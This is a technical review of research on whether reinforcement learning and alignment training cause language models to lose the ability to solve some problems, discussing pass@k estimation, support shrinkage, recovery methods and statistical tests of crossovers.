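# Evidence of Capability Losses That Resist Recovery After Alignment Training

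## What would show that a capability is gone and not just hidden?

Developers build a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, they train it on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and makes a poor assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, received a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. It produced three more requests for stories. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining. It turns the base model into an assistant or into a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering.

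Post-training also weakens some capabilities. Many of these losses disappear with a better prompt or a little more training, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that alignment only teaches a model which style of output to use. Other losses seem harder to reverse. Researchers have reported mathematics problems that reinforcement-trained models no longer solve even in thousands of attempts, facts that instruction-tuned models no longer produce, and a lasting loss of variety in models' answers. Judging these reports requires knowing what kind of test could distinguish a lost ability from one that the model still has but rarely shows.

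### Post-training and the alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, in three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, the contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output a person would prefer. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its outputs scored well with the reward model. For the largest model, this training took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Even so, labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

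Newer recipes keep the SFT step and often replace the rest. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better, and needs no reward model. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final number is right or whether a program passes its tests. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a pipeline that runs SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, but the order varies between developers. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO and ended with a further alignment stage.

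A few developers release a checkpoint, a copy of the model, after every training stage, so outsiders can see at which stage an ability drops. The Olmo 3 family is the most useful case. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), covers a reasoning line called Think, a conversational line called Instruct, and an experiment that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examines 13 of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints, all descended from one base model pretrained on about 6 trillion tokens. The Think line used around 200,000 pairs for DPO and around 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Six of the 13 checkpoints skipped SFT and DPO, so neither can have caused a loss that appears in them.

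Capability lost through alignment is usually called the alignment tax. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used the term for the performance a model loses when steered with a long prompt of sample conversations. The prompt made small models worse at tasks such as coding but had little effect on large ones. Ouyang and colleagues then measured the losses from training itself. After reinforcement learning, their models fell behind GPT-3 on two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), on a commonsense test (HellaSwag) and on translation from French to English. Mixing in updates that raised the likelihood of pretraining text reduced the losses on every dataset and took the model past GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but the model still trailed on DROP, on translation and on a later version of SQuAD. A heavier penalty for drifting away from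 the starting model worked less well and never fully restored performance on DROP or SQuAD.

Their reason for caring was partly strategic. If aligned models are less capable, developers have an incentive to deploy unaligned ones.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) later repeats the before-and-after comparison with an openly available 3-billion-parameter model, while *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies the term "alignment tax" to losses on tasks outside the training domain. Both measure the tax as a difference between two average scores, but an average can stay level while the model swaps one set of correct answers for another. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that this matters for knowledge, since knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore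 count the individual questions that a model answers correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it, then subtract the number expected from guessing alone. Without this correction, a model that guessed at random on yes-or-no questions both times would appear to have forgotten a quarter of them.

Even the corrected count does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Harmon and colleagues warn that it may measure a failure to elicit information that is still in the model.

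### Why "gone" needs a sampling budget

Strictly speaking, a language model never loses the ability to give any particular answer. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that are all above zero. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is above zero too. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, start from the point that every finite answer has some probability both before and after training. Common decoding settings do rule answers out. Top-p sampling at 0.95, for example, drops the least likely tokens at each step, but anyone who runs the model can switch it off. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that even random tokens would spell out a correct solution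 in an astronomically large number of attempts.

So a claim of loss has to name a number of attempts. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives the formula for one problem. If a single answer is correct with probability p, and the answers are independent draws, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

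pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The score for a benchmark is the average of this quantity over its problems.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) gives an example of how sharply pass@k can react. If a model solves a problem with probability 0.01 per attempt, it succeeds at least once in 256 attempts with probability 0.92. If training lowers the per-attempt probability to 0.0001, the chance of at least one success falls to 0.025. An evaluator taking 256 samples will then nearly always record the problem as lost, although the model still solves it about once in ten thousand tries. The same arithmetic explains how a model can improve on a single attempt and get worse on many. Gains on moderately difficult problems show up at k = 1, where the hard problems barely count, and the damage to the hard ones becomes visible only when k is large.

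Nobody knows p, of course, and evaluators have to estimate it from samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that the obvious method, which puts the observed success rate into the formula, is biased. They took the measure over from earlier work on turning pseudocode into programs and supplied the estimator that most later studies use. Draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

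1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. Say a model gives ten answers and one is correct. Five answers picked from the ten include the correct one half the time, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.5. The obvious method would give 1 − 0.9^5, or about 0.41. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists what the estimator needs in order to work well: independent draws, and an n that is reasonably large relative to k. When n equals k, the estimate for a single problem can only be 0 or 1.

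Wu and colleagues count a problem as part of a model's empirical support if the model solves it at least once within a stated sampling budget. Support shrinkage is the set of problems that the model solved before training but not afterwards, at the same budget and with the same checker. The sampling budget limits how small a chance of success this method can rule out. After zero successes in n independent draws, the 95 percent confidence upper limit on p, the chance of solving the problem on a single draw, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 8,192 draws the limit is about 0.00037. For 256 draws it is about 0.012, so a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts could still look lost.

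When a model gets n attempts at each problem, the ones it rarely solves can appear lost or gained by chance. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability 1/n per attempt, both before and after training. It has about a 63 percent chance of solving the problem at least once before training and about a 37 percent chance of failing every attempt afterward. The problem therefore counts as lost in nearly a quarter of such comparisons, and as gained just as often, though nothing has changed. A list of lost problems means little unless it is compared with the list of gained ones.

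With a very large sampling budget, a model can get a question right by chance. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would almost certainly get any given question right at least once in 8,192 tries. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare correct answers and judged most of it sound. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their checkers may look only at the final answer, so even infrequent false acceptances can affect the count of solved questions at large budgets. The token limit, which is the maximum length allowed for one answer, also matters. Evaluators usually score an unfinished answer as wrong, which puts the model that writes longer answers at a disadvantage.

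### Recovery attempts and what each can bring in from outside

An ability that stays lost at a large budget may still be suppressed, meaning that the model's weights hold it but ordinary use does not bring it out. Or it may be removed, which here means that a stated set of recovery attempts, none of which supplies the ability from outside, has failed to bring it back. The condition about outside supply matters most because the more forceful recovery methods can themselves put the ability into the model.

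Drawing more samples is the mildest method because it doesn't change the model. Any sound solution that turns up was therefore already within the model's reach, unless it was a lucky guess. The drawback is that it can take a very large number of attempts. In Yang's example, the model would need about 25,700, a hundred times as many as before, to get back to a 0.92 chance of success. An ability that takes that many attempts to appear still exists in principle, but few users would ever see it.

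Raising the temperature is nearly as harmless, because it adds no information about the problem. Temperature divides the scores before the softmax step, so a higher value spreads probability more evenly over the tokens. Chen and colleagues found that the best setting depends on the number of attempts. For one of their models it was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred, since many attempts help only if they differ. A comparison at one fixed temperature may therefore put one of the two models at a disadvantage, so a careful study tries several. At very high temperatures, though, the output becomes random tokens, and any success is luck.

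Prompts are more ambiguous. An instruction to answer in a certain format carries nothing about the substance, but worked examples may carry a lot if one of them uses the trick that the test problem requires. Harmon and colleagues gave their base models a few examples solely to teach the answer format. A model can also come to need such help after further training. When they gave a plain question without examples to a model that had been further pretrained on code, it might answer and then continue into code, which made the answer hard to extract. Adding examples reduced the problem, so this is a mild form of suppressed capability. Yue and colleagues gave base models no examples, so that the base and trained models faced the same prompt. This probably works against the base model, which often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text, so where the base model still does better, the prompt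 is unlikely to be the reason.

Researchers can also write the opening of the answer and let the model continue. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses a blank reasoning section to make a reasoning model answer directly. More often, the opening is the first part of a correct solution. A longer opening makes success weaker evidence that the model still has the capability, because the supplied text may contain the hard step, but it makes failure stronger evidence that the capability is gone. Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's own correct reasoning, and the reinforcement-trained model still failed most of the problems it had stopped solving. If a model cannot finish a solution with that much help, a better prompt is unlikely to restore what it has lost.

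Recovering a capability by mixing the post-trained model with an earlier version of itself does not show that the post-trained weights still contain it, because the earlier model may supply it. The mixing can be done by averaging the two models' weights, or by running both and combining their scores for each next token. At the extreme, using only the base model guarantees recovery but reveals nothing about the post-trained weights. The pretraining updates in InstructGPT raise a similar doubt, since training on pretraining text may reteach what reinforcement learning wears away. Such methods can still be worth using, because they show that a developer need not accept the loss, and how much of the benefit of post-training survives the repair. Harmon and colleagues list the weight averaging in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* as a success, but report that merging models did not reliably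 reduce forgetting in the pipelines they tested.

Light fine-tuning, a short further round of training, is the most forceful way to try to recover an ability, and its results are the hardest to interpret. If the ability returns after a few hundred examples, they may have reopened access to it or taught it. Wu and colleagues trained a base model on about 103,000 mathematics problems with SFT and tested it on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. At 256 samples per question, the trained model solved 49 questions that the base model had missed and missed 25 that the base model had solved. This was far more training than light fine-tuning involves, but light fine-tuning could also teach an ability rather than reopen access to it. Yue and colleagues likewise found that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's answers, extends the range of problems it can solve.

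To tell whether fine-tuning recovers lost items or teaches them anew, a researcher can fine-tune the model on some of the items it has lost and test it only on the others. This works best for isolated facts, because training on one person's birthplace teaches nothing about another's. If the facts left out of fine-tuning also return, the model must have had them all along, and the training only made them easier to reach. The relearning experiments on facts missing from instruction-tuned models use this design.

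In mathematics, recovery on held-back problems is weaker evidence that the capability was only hidden, because the model could have learned a new method from the fine-tuning problems that also solves the held-back ones. A fair test therefore needs a comparison model that never solved the held-back problems and receives the same fine-tuning. If the comparison model catches up just as fast, the recovery is not evidence that any of the original capability survived.

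## Do reinforcement-trained models solve fewer distinct problems than their base models?

Most reinforcement-trained models that researchers have tested solve fewer distinct problems than their base models when both get enough attempts per problem, though the gap is often only a few percent of a benchmark. The best-known evidence comes from Yue and colleagues, who in April 2025 compared open models before and after RLVR at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Wu and colleagues then counted the questions that models had gained or lost the ability to solve after the training.

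### The crossover

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues started from true base models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. Most of the trained counterparts came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that applies reinforcement learning to base models without SFT first. Its developers used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each training problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right.

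The six test sets ranged from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, to AIME24, the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at temperature 0.6 with a token limit of 16,384.

With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than their base models. As the number of attempts grew, the trained models' curves flattened while the base models' kept climbing, with the crossover somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percent, or roughly two dozen questions, at 128 attempts per problem. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which perform strongly on AIME24, began nearly 30 percent ahead of their base models there but ended up behind.

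The same pattern appeared in programming and in mathematics with images, but the starting models in those tests were not base models. Open projects in these areas usually start reinforcement learning from an instruction-tuned model because training directly from the base model is unstable. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of reinforcement learning, not that of the earlier supervised fine-tuning. One advantage of the programming tests is that a program almost never passes a full set of unit tests by luck.

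The trade-off also appears in accuracy on individual questions. Yue and colleagues sorted the Minerva questions by how often Qwen2.5-7B answered them correctly and found that training increased the number with accuracy near 1 or exactly 0 and reduced the number around 0.1 or 0.2. The additional questions near 1 raise the score at k = 1, while those at 0 lower it at large k.

### Which problems drop out

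Yue and colleagues also list the individual problems each model solved. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 questions and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a stretch of 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. Both models solved 19 of the same problems, so the trained model failed on four that the base model solved and solved one that the base model did not.

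These lists are short. If losses and gains were equally likely, four losses without a gain would happen one time in sixteen. Across both lists, eight losses against one gain would happen only about one time in fifty. The scarcity of gains is just as informative, since the AIME24 model solved none of the seven questions its base model had left unsolved.

Lucky guesses could inflate either model's list of solved problems. To reduce this effect, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME24 questions that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. This left 18 of the 30 questions, and the crossover remained. They then read every correct answer to the hardest remaining questions, those with accuracy above 0 but below 5 percent. The base model had solved seven of these. They set one aside as ambiguous and found at least one sound solution for five of the other six. The trained model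 had solved six, and four of those had a sound solution. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 rarely solved questions had a sound solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model.

One of the solutions the paper prints as correct shows how much judgment this check involves. The problem gives the number of a town's 900 residents who own each of four things, and the numbers who own exactly two and exactly three of them, and asks how many own all four. After several false starts, the base model reaches an equation of the right form, but it adds the four ownership counts to get 1,924 instead of 2,024 and subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so its method, which is sound, still gives the right answer, 73. A stricter reader would have counted fewer successes, possibly for both models.

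### Does the trained model reason in new ways?

A trained model could solve only old problems and still solve them by new methods. To test this, Yue and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is for a given model. For a text of T tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(token | everything before it)),

so a low value means that the model finds the text likely. They took two AIME24 problems, sampled 16 answers to each from the base model and 16 from the trained one, and computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range that the base model's own answers covered. From this they conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model.

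The test does not fully support that conclusion, because it covers only two problems and perplexity averages over every token in an answer. If a 1,000-token answer contains one decisive step to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000, that step raises the perplexity of the whole answer by less than 1 percent. The result does show that the trained model's typical answer is ordinary text for the base model, but the test could miss an unusual idea inside it.

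Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, looked for such new steps more directly, in 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters whose starting models already reasoned at length. He gave each model eight attempts per problem and counted a problem as newly solved only if the starting model had finished all eight answers and got every one wrong. After he subtracted the reverse cases, the newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5 percent held up when he resampled them or read the answers. This supports the claim that training adds little, but eight attempts are too few to detect the losses that appear at large k.

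### Training length matters more than the algorithm

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, separately with each of six reinforcement learning algorithms. They tested the resulting models on 821 held-back Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a set of 500 other competition problems. On the held-back Omni-MATH problems, every trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so none came close to reliably solving the problems that the base model solved only rarely. On MATH500 the gap was 21 to 23 points.

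The comparison at large k is less uniform than the released models suggest. On MATH500 all six trained models finished slightly above the base model at k = 256, with scores from 96.4 to 97.4 percent against 96.2. On the held-back Omni-MATH problems three of the six were level with the base model or marginally above it. The clear losses came when the researchers continued the GRPO run:

| GRPO training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
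|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Between steps 150 and 450, the model's score on the held-back problems rose about three points with one attempt per problem but fell more than four points with 256 attempts. By the end it was 5.2 points behind the base model, or about 43 of the 821 problems. On MATH500 the final deficit was four problems, which is small enough to be noise.

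The selection committee of the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2025), which gave the paper a runner-up award, wrote that under RLVR "the broader solution space shrinks". The table supports a more qualified claim, because early in training there was little or no shrinkage and most of the improvement at k = 1 had already occurred.

Yue and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty, which grows as the trained model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, although it might be expected to protect coverage. In another experiment, they sampled 32 answers per training problem instead of 8. This raised pass@128 somewhat, but the base model still overtook the trained model when both were given enough attempts. They stopped that run after 220 steps because of the compute it required, before pass@1 had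 levelled off, so some of the gain in pass@128 may come from the shorter training.

Training on mathematics doesn't always reduce coverage. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned by imitating the long solutions of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, stayed above its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. For a closer comparison, Wu and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model from their SFT experiment, and trained it on the same problems with DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored 40.8 percent with one attempt and the SFT model scored 36.0. With 256 attempts, the SFT model scored 66.9 percent, the base model 63.2, and the DAPO model 55.2. Across six benchmarks, SFT never reduced the number of questions solved, while DAPO reduced it on four. On OlympiadBench, where SFT had gained more questions than it lost, DAPO lost 61 and gained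 25.

### Four possible outcomes for each question

A pass@k curve gives only totals, so Wu and colleagues sort every question into one of four groups: solved by both models (preserved), only by the trained model (gained, or support expansion), only by the base model (lost, or support shrinkage), or by neither (out of support). They applied this to eight released models, with 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics for the reasoning models and 1,024 or 2,048 in most other subjects. For OLMo-2, they used 256 attempts per question.

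| Trained model | Preserved | Lost | Gained | Out of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 163 | 36 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus-14B | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 104 | 83 | 599 |
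| OVR-7B (questions with images) | 781 | 4 | 3 | 516 |

The trained models still solve most of the questions their starting models could solve. For the first ProRL model, 71 percent of the questions are preserved, 5 percent lost, 1 percent gained and 24 percent out of support. It retains 94 percent of what its starting model could solve, and new questions make up 1.5 percent of its successes. The two 14-billion-parameter models retain 99 percent.

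Losses outnumber gains in every row, but some rows are stronger evidence than others. Chance alone would easily produce a split of 23 to 16 or 4 to 3, and 104 to 83 is not far outside the range expected by chance. Chance would very rarely produce 163 to 36 or 86 to 26. None of the eight starting models is a base model. Most come from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, which had already learned from a stronger model. The table therefore measures what reinforcement learning does to a model that SFT has already changed.

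The losses extend beyond mathematics. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the first ProRL model lost 26 and gained 3. Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles, shows how different the effect can be from one task to the next:

- On a hard version of graph coloring, ProRL solved 96 percent of the puzzles at the first attempt and its starting model 12 percent. With 2,048 attempts both solved all of them.
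- On graph coloring with 20 vertices, ProRL solved everything within 8 attempts, while the starting model was still at 90 percent after 4,096.
- On a task that asks for powers of numbers, ProRL reached 90 percent within 8 attempts and was still at 90 percent after 1,024. The starting model reached 100 percent after 32.

The flat line in the last case is the clearest sign of shrinkage in the study. On one puzzle in ten, the trained model found no solution in roughly a thousand further attempts, while the starting model had needed a few dozen to find one. Wu and colleagues had to convert many of the starting model's answers into the format that the puzzle checker expected, since ProRL had trained on this collection and already used that format. Without the conversion, differences in notation would have looked like abilities the trained model had gained.

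They also measured the models' probabilities directly, which avoids sampling luck. They took reasoning written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how likely it was under ProRL and under its starting model. On the questions that ProRL had lost, this reasoning became less likely. For Claude's solutions to AIME24 questions, perplexity rose from 1.70 to 2.12. On the OlympiadBench questions that ProRL had gained, perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38. This suggests that the losses are real, but perplexity also rose on questions that neither model solved, from 8.76 to 14.91 for Claude's AIME24 solutions. Part of the rise may therefore be a general drift away from the way other models write.

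Wu and colleagues also tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO, and the results were similar to those of the GRPO run. On OlympiadBench, pass@256 fell from 88.0 to 79.7 percent. The number of questions that only the starting model solved grew from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while the number that only the trained model solved fell from 13 to 5. On Minerva and AIME25, the model solved more questions than its starting model partway through training but fewer at the end.

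### More varied tokens, less varied answers

One natural explanation is that the trained model has become less random, so extra attempts keep producing the same thing. Wu and colleagues found that this depends on where one measures the randomness. Token-level entropy is the average uncertainty over the next token as the model writes. Answer-level entropy ignores the wording and looks only at the final answers. If a share p_j of the 32 sampled answers to a question give the result j, it equals

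−Σ p_j log p_j,

which is 0 when all 32 agree and about 0.69 when they split evenly between two results.

Answer-level entropy fell in every pair of models compared. For ProRL it fell from 1.30 to 0.66, roughly equivalent to going from four equally common answers to two. Token-level entropy rose for ProRL (from 0.44 to 0.52) and DAPO-32B (from 0.18 to 0.29), but fell for the two AceReason models and Skywork. A model can therefore vary its wording more than before and still reach the same answer more often.

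Lower answer-level entropy isn't a loss in itself. When a question has one right answer, a model should give it consistently, and ProRL's average accuracy rose from 54.5 to 65.4 percent over the same comparison. The measure also counts unfinished outputs as one more kind of answer, so a model can score lower just by finishing more often. Lower entropy is harmful when a model settles on a wrong answer, because further samples then repeat it. Wu and colleagues don't report entropy separately for the lost questions, so their data don't show how often this happens.

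Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched that of the base model at temperature 0.6. On AMC23, a set of 40 contest questions, this took a temperature of 0.9. Pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so low entropy can explain at most part of the loss of coverage.

### Model size, noise and token limits

The largest models in both studies have 32 billion parameters. In Wu and colleagues' table, the net loss shrinks with size, from 127 questions for the first 1.5-billion-parameter model to 15 and 7 for the two 14-billion-parameter models. But the larger models come from different developers with different recipes, so size may not be the cause. One of the larger gaps that Yue and colleagues report, about 9 percent on Minerva, is for a 32-billion-parameter model.

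Some trained models at this scale gain coverage. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what a program should do. Within 256 attempts on about 300 problems, the reinforcement-trained version solved 33 that its SFT starting model never solved, and missed one that the starting model had solved. In competitive programming, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports a pass@256 of about 0.73 after reinforcement learning on writing solutions, against less than 0.6 for the SFT model. Reinforcement learning can therefore extend what a model solves. Researchers have also begun to train for coverage directly. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) reward a group of answers for containing at least one good one.

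Noise is a larger problem on small benchmarks such as AIME24, where one question is worth 3.3 points. Yue and colleagues drew only as many answers per problem as the largest k they plotted, so the right-hand end of each curve, where the base model's lead is usually widest, comes from a single batch of samples with no averaging. Neither study tests its crossovers for statistical significance. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* has since provided a paired test that compares the two models on the same prompts.

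Token limits could bias the comparison in either direction. ProRL writes shorter answers than its starting model, averaging 6,479 tokens against 10,422, so a limit cuts off the starting model more often, and the true loss of coverage may be larger than the table shows. DAPO-32B writes longer answers than its base model, averaging 4,989 tokens against 1,426, and its answers to the hardest questions are longer still. A limit of 16,384 tokens could therefore cause some problems to be counted as lost that the trained model would have solved with more tokens.

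## Does the shortfall survive stricter measurement?

A smaller shortfall survives stricter measurement. In 2026, Chen Yang, a statistician at Texas A&M University, retested released models with a method designed for comparing whole pass@k curves. Most of the crossovers visible in the plots could have been due to chance, but under the cleanest conditions, two of four trained models fell behind their starting models by about two percentage points. The same year, Shan Yang, an independent researcher, examined what makes up the other half of the crossover, the trained models' lead at a single attempt.

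### Why a crossing on a plot can be noise

Every point on a pass@k curve comes from the same set of answers, so a few lucky answers can raise the curve at every large k. Suppose an evaluator draws 256 answers to each problem, and the base model gets one hard problem right exactly once. That answer adds k/256 to the problem's estimated pass@k, which is negligible at k = 1 but counts the problem as fully solved at k = 256. A base model's lead at a hundred neighboring values of k is therefore little more evidence than a lead at one of them.

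Error bars at each k aren't enough to establish a crossover, because the trained model must be both ahead at some small k and behind at some larger one. Repeated training runs aren't enough either. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, reports the variation across three runs, which shows whether another run would give a similar curve, but not whether another set of problems would.

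Chen Yang starts from the difference between the two models on the same problems:

D(k) = pass@k of the trained model − pass@k of the base model.

A crossover is a change in D(k) from positive to negative as k increases. To estimate how far the measured curve could drift by chance, the test randomly reweights the problems 4,000 times and each time records the weighted curve's largest deviation from the measured curve at any k, in standard errors. A band wide enough to hold 95 percent of these deviations covers the entire true curve with about 95 percent confidence, whereas ordinary error bars cover one point each. A crossover counts only if the whole band lies above zero at some k and below zero at a larger one. A companion test checks only whether the trained model falls behind at any k.

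Each problem keeps the same weight at every k, so neighboring points move together as they do in real data. A simpler method tests every k separately and requires much stronger evidence each time. In simulations based on one real pair of models, this method detected a genuine loss 11 percent of the time, while the shared weights detected it 22 percent of the time.

### Nine released models

The first retest compared nine released models with their starting models on 1,000 problems, at token limits from about 3,000 to 16,000. Half the problems came from MATH500 and half from the training data of DeepScaleR-1.5B, one of the nine.

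Four of the nine were the SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used as their main evidence in mathematics. All four curves crossed, between 25 and 74 attempts. Only the 7-billion-parameter model met the criterion. The upper edge of its band was below zero from 114 attempts on, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Nine independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, have about a 37 percent chance of producing at least one. After Chen Yang tightened the threshold to allow for multiple tests, none of the nine met the criterion.

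That is weak evidence that nothing was lost. At 128 attempts, the SimpleRL models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trailed by 2.5, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points. The direction is consistent, though the evidence for each model is thin. ProRL trailed by 0.9 points at 256 attempts. In simulations, testing on 1,000 problems gave a 21 percent chance of detecting a loss like that, and an 80 percent chance would require 8,000 problems.

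The choice of problems matters too. Qwen2.5-7B solves about 96 percent of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so the set contains few problems that the model solves only rarely, which are the ones most at risk of being lost in training. On the harder Minerva set, Yue and colleagues found the 32-billion-parameter base model ahead by roughly two dozen of 272 questions. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large unless the two models disagreed on about 150 questions or more. The retest did not use Minerva, so it does not test that result. However, Minerva gave one of the widest gaps among many comparisons, and the widest gap usually overstates the typical one.

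Adding problems to a benchmark helps detect a loss more than adding attempts at each problem. Measurements vary by chance because of both the answers a model samples and the problems the benchmark includes. Extra attempts reduce only the first source of variation. The second is large because two problems that the base model solves equally often can have very different solve rates after training. For DeepScaleR at a 16,000-token limit, a test with about a million answers spread over 4,000 problems would detect the loss 88 percent of the time under a strict threshold, compared with 49 percent if the same number of answers were spread over 1,000 problems. More samples can't make up for the small number of problems in a 30-question contest such as AIME24.

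### How the token limit changes the result

DeepScaleR-1.5B began as a small model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and its developers then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Chen Yang compared it with that starting model on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits:

| Token limit | Starting model cut off | DeepScaleR cut off | Lead at one attempt (points) | Lead at the largest k (points) | Crossover supported? |
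|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 | 0.5 (k = 64) | no |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) | no |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) | yes |

More than half of DeepScaleR's lead at the 8,000-token limit came from its starting model running out of tokens before finishing. DeepScaleR fell behind at large k only when the starting model had enough tokens to finish, so in this case the short limit hid a crossover.

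A limit on answer length can also create a measured loss. On two sets of programming problems, neither DeepScaleR nor ProRL showed a supported loss with an 8,000-token limit. A 2,000-token limit cut off half of the starting model's answers and between 61 and 82 percent of the trained models' answers. Both trained models then scored significantly below the starting model at every k up to 64.

The most extreme case is Qwen2.5-1.5B, which failed to finish 78 percent of its answers within an 8,000-token limit. Its SimpleRL version led by 26 points with one attempt and by 38 points with 128 attempts. Much of that lead may come from the SimpleRL version having learned to end its answers.

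### Four models on 1,060 new problems

To remove these complications, Chen Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems, discarded any that appeared in DeepScaleR's training data, raised the token limit to 32,768, and fixed the analysis plan before sampling began. Each model answered every problem 128 times. In the table below, "lost" means that only the starting model solved the problem, and "gained" means that only the trained model did. The gains are calculated from the published figures, using the fact that the trained model's lead at 128 attempts equals gains minus losses, divided by 1,060.

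| Trained model | Lead at one attempt (points) | Lead at 128 attempts (points) | Lost | Gained | Crossover supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 | −2.0 | 33 | 12 | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 | −2.1 | 33 | 11 | yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 5.3 | 0.8 | 14 | 22 | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 | −0.1 | 22 | 21 | no |

Both 1.5-billion-parameter models lost about three problems for each one they gained. The test estimates that DeepScaleR first falls behind between 11 and 61 attempts, and ProRL between 12 and 63. Both results also remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

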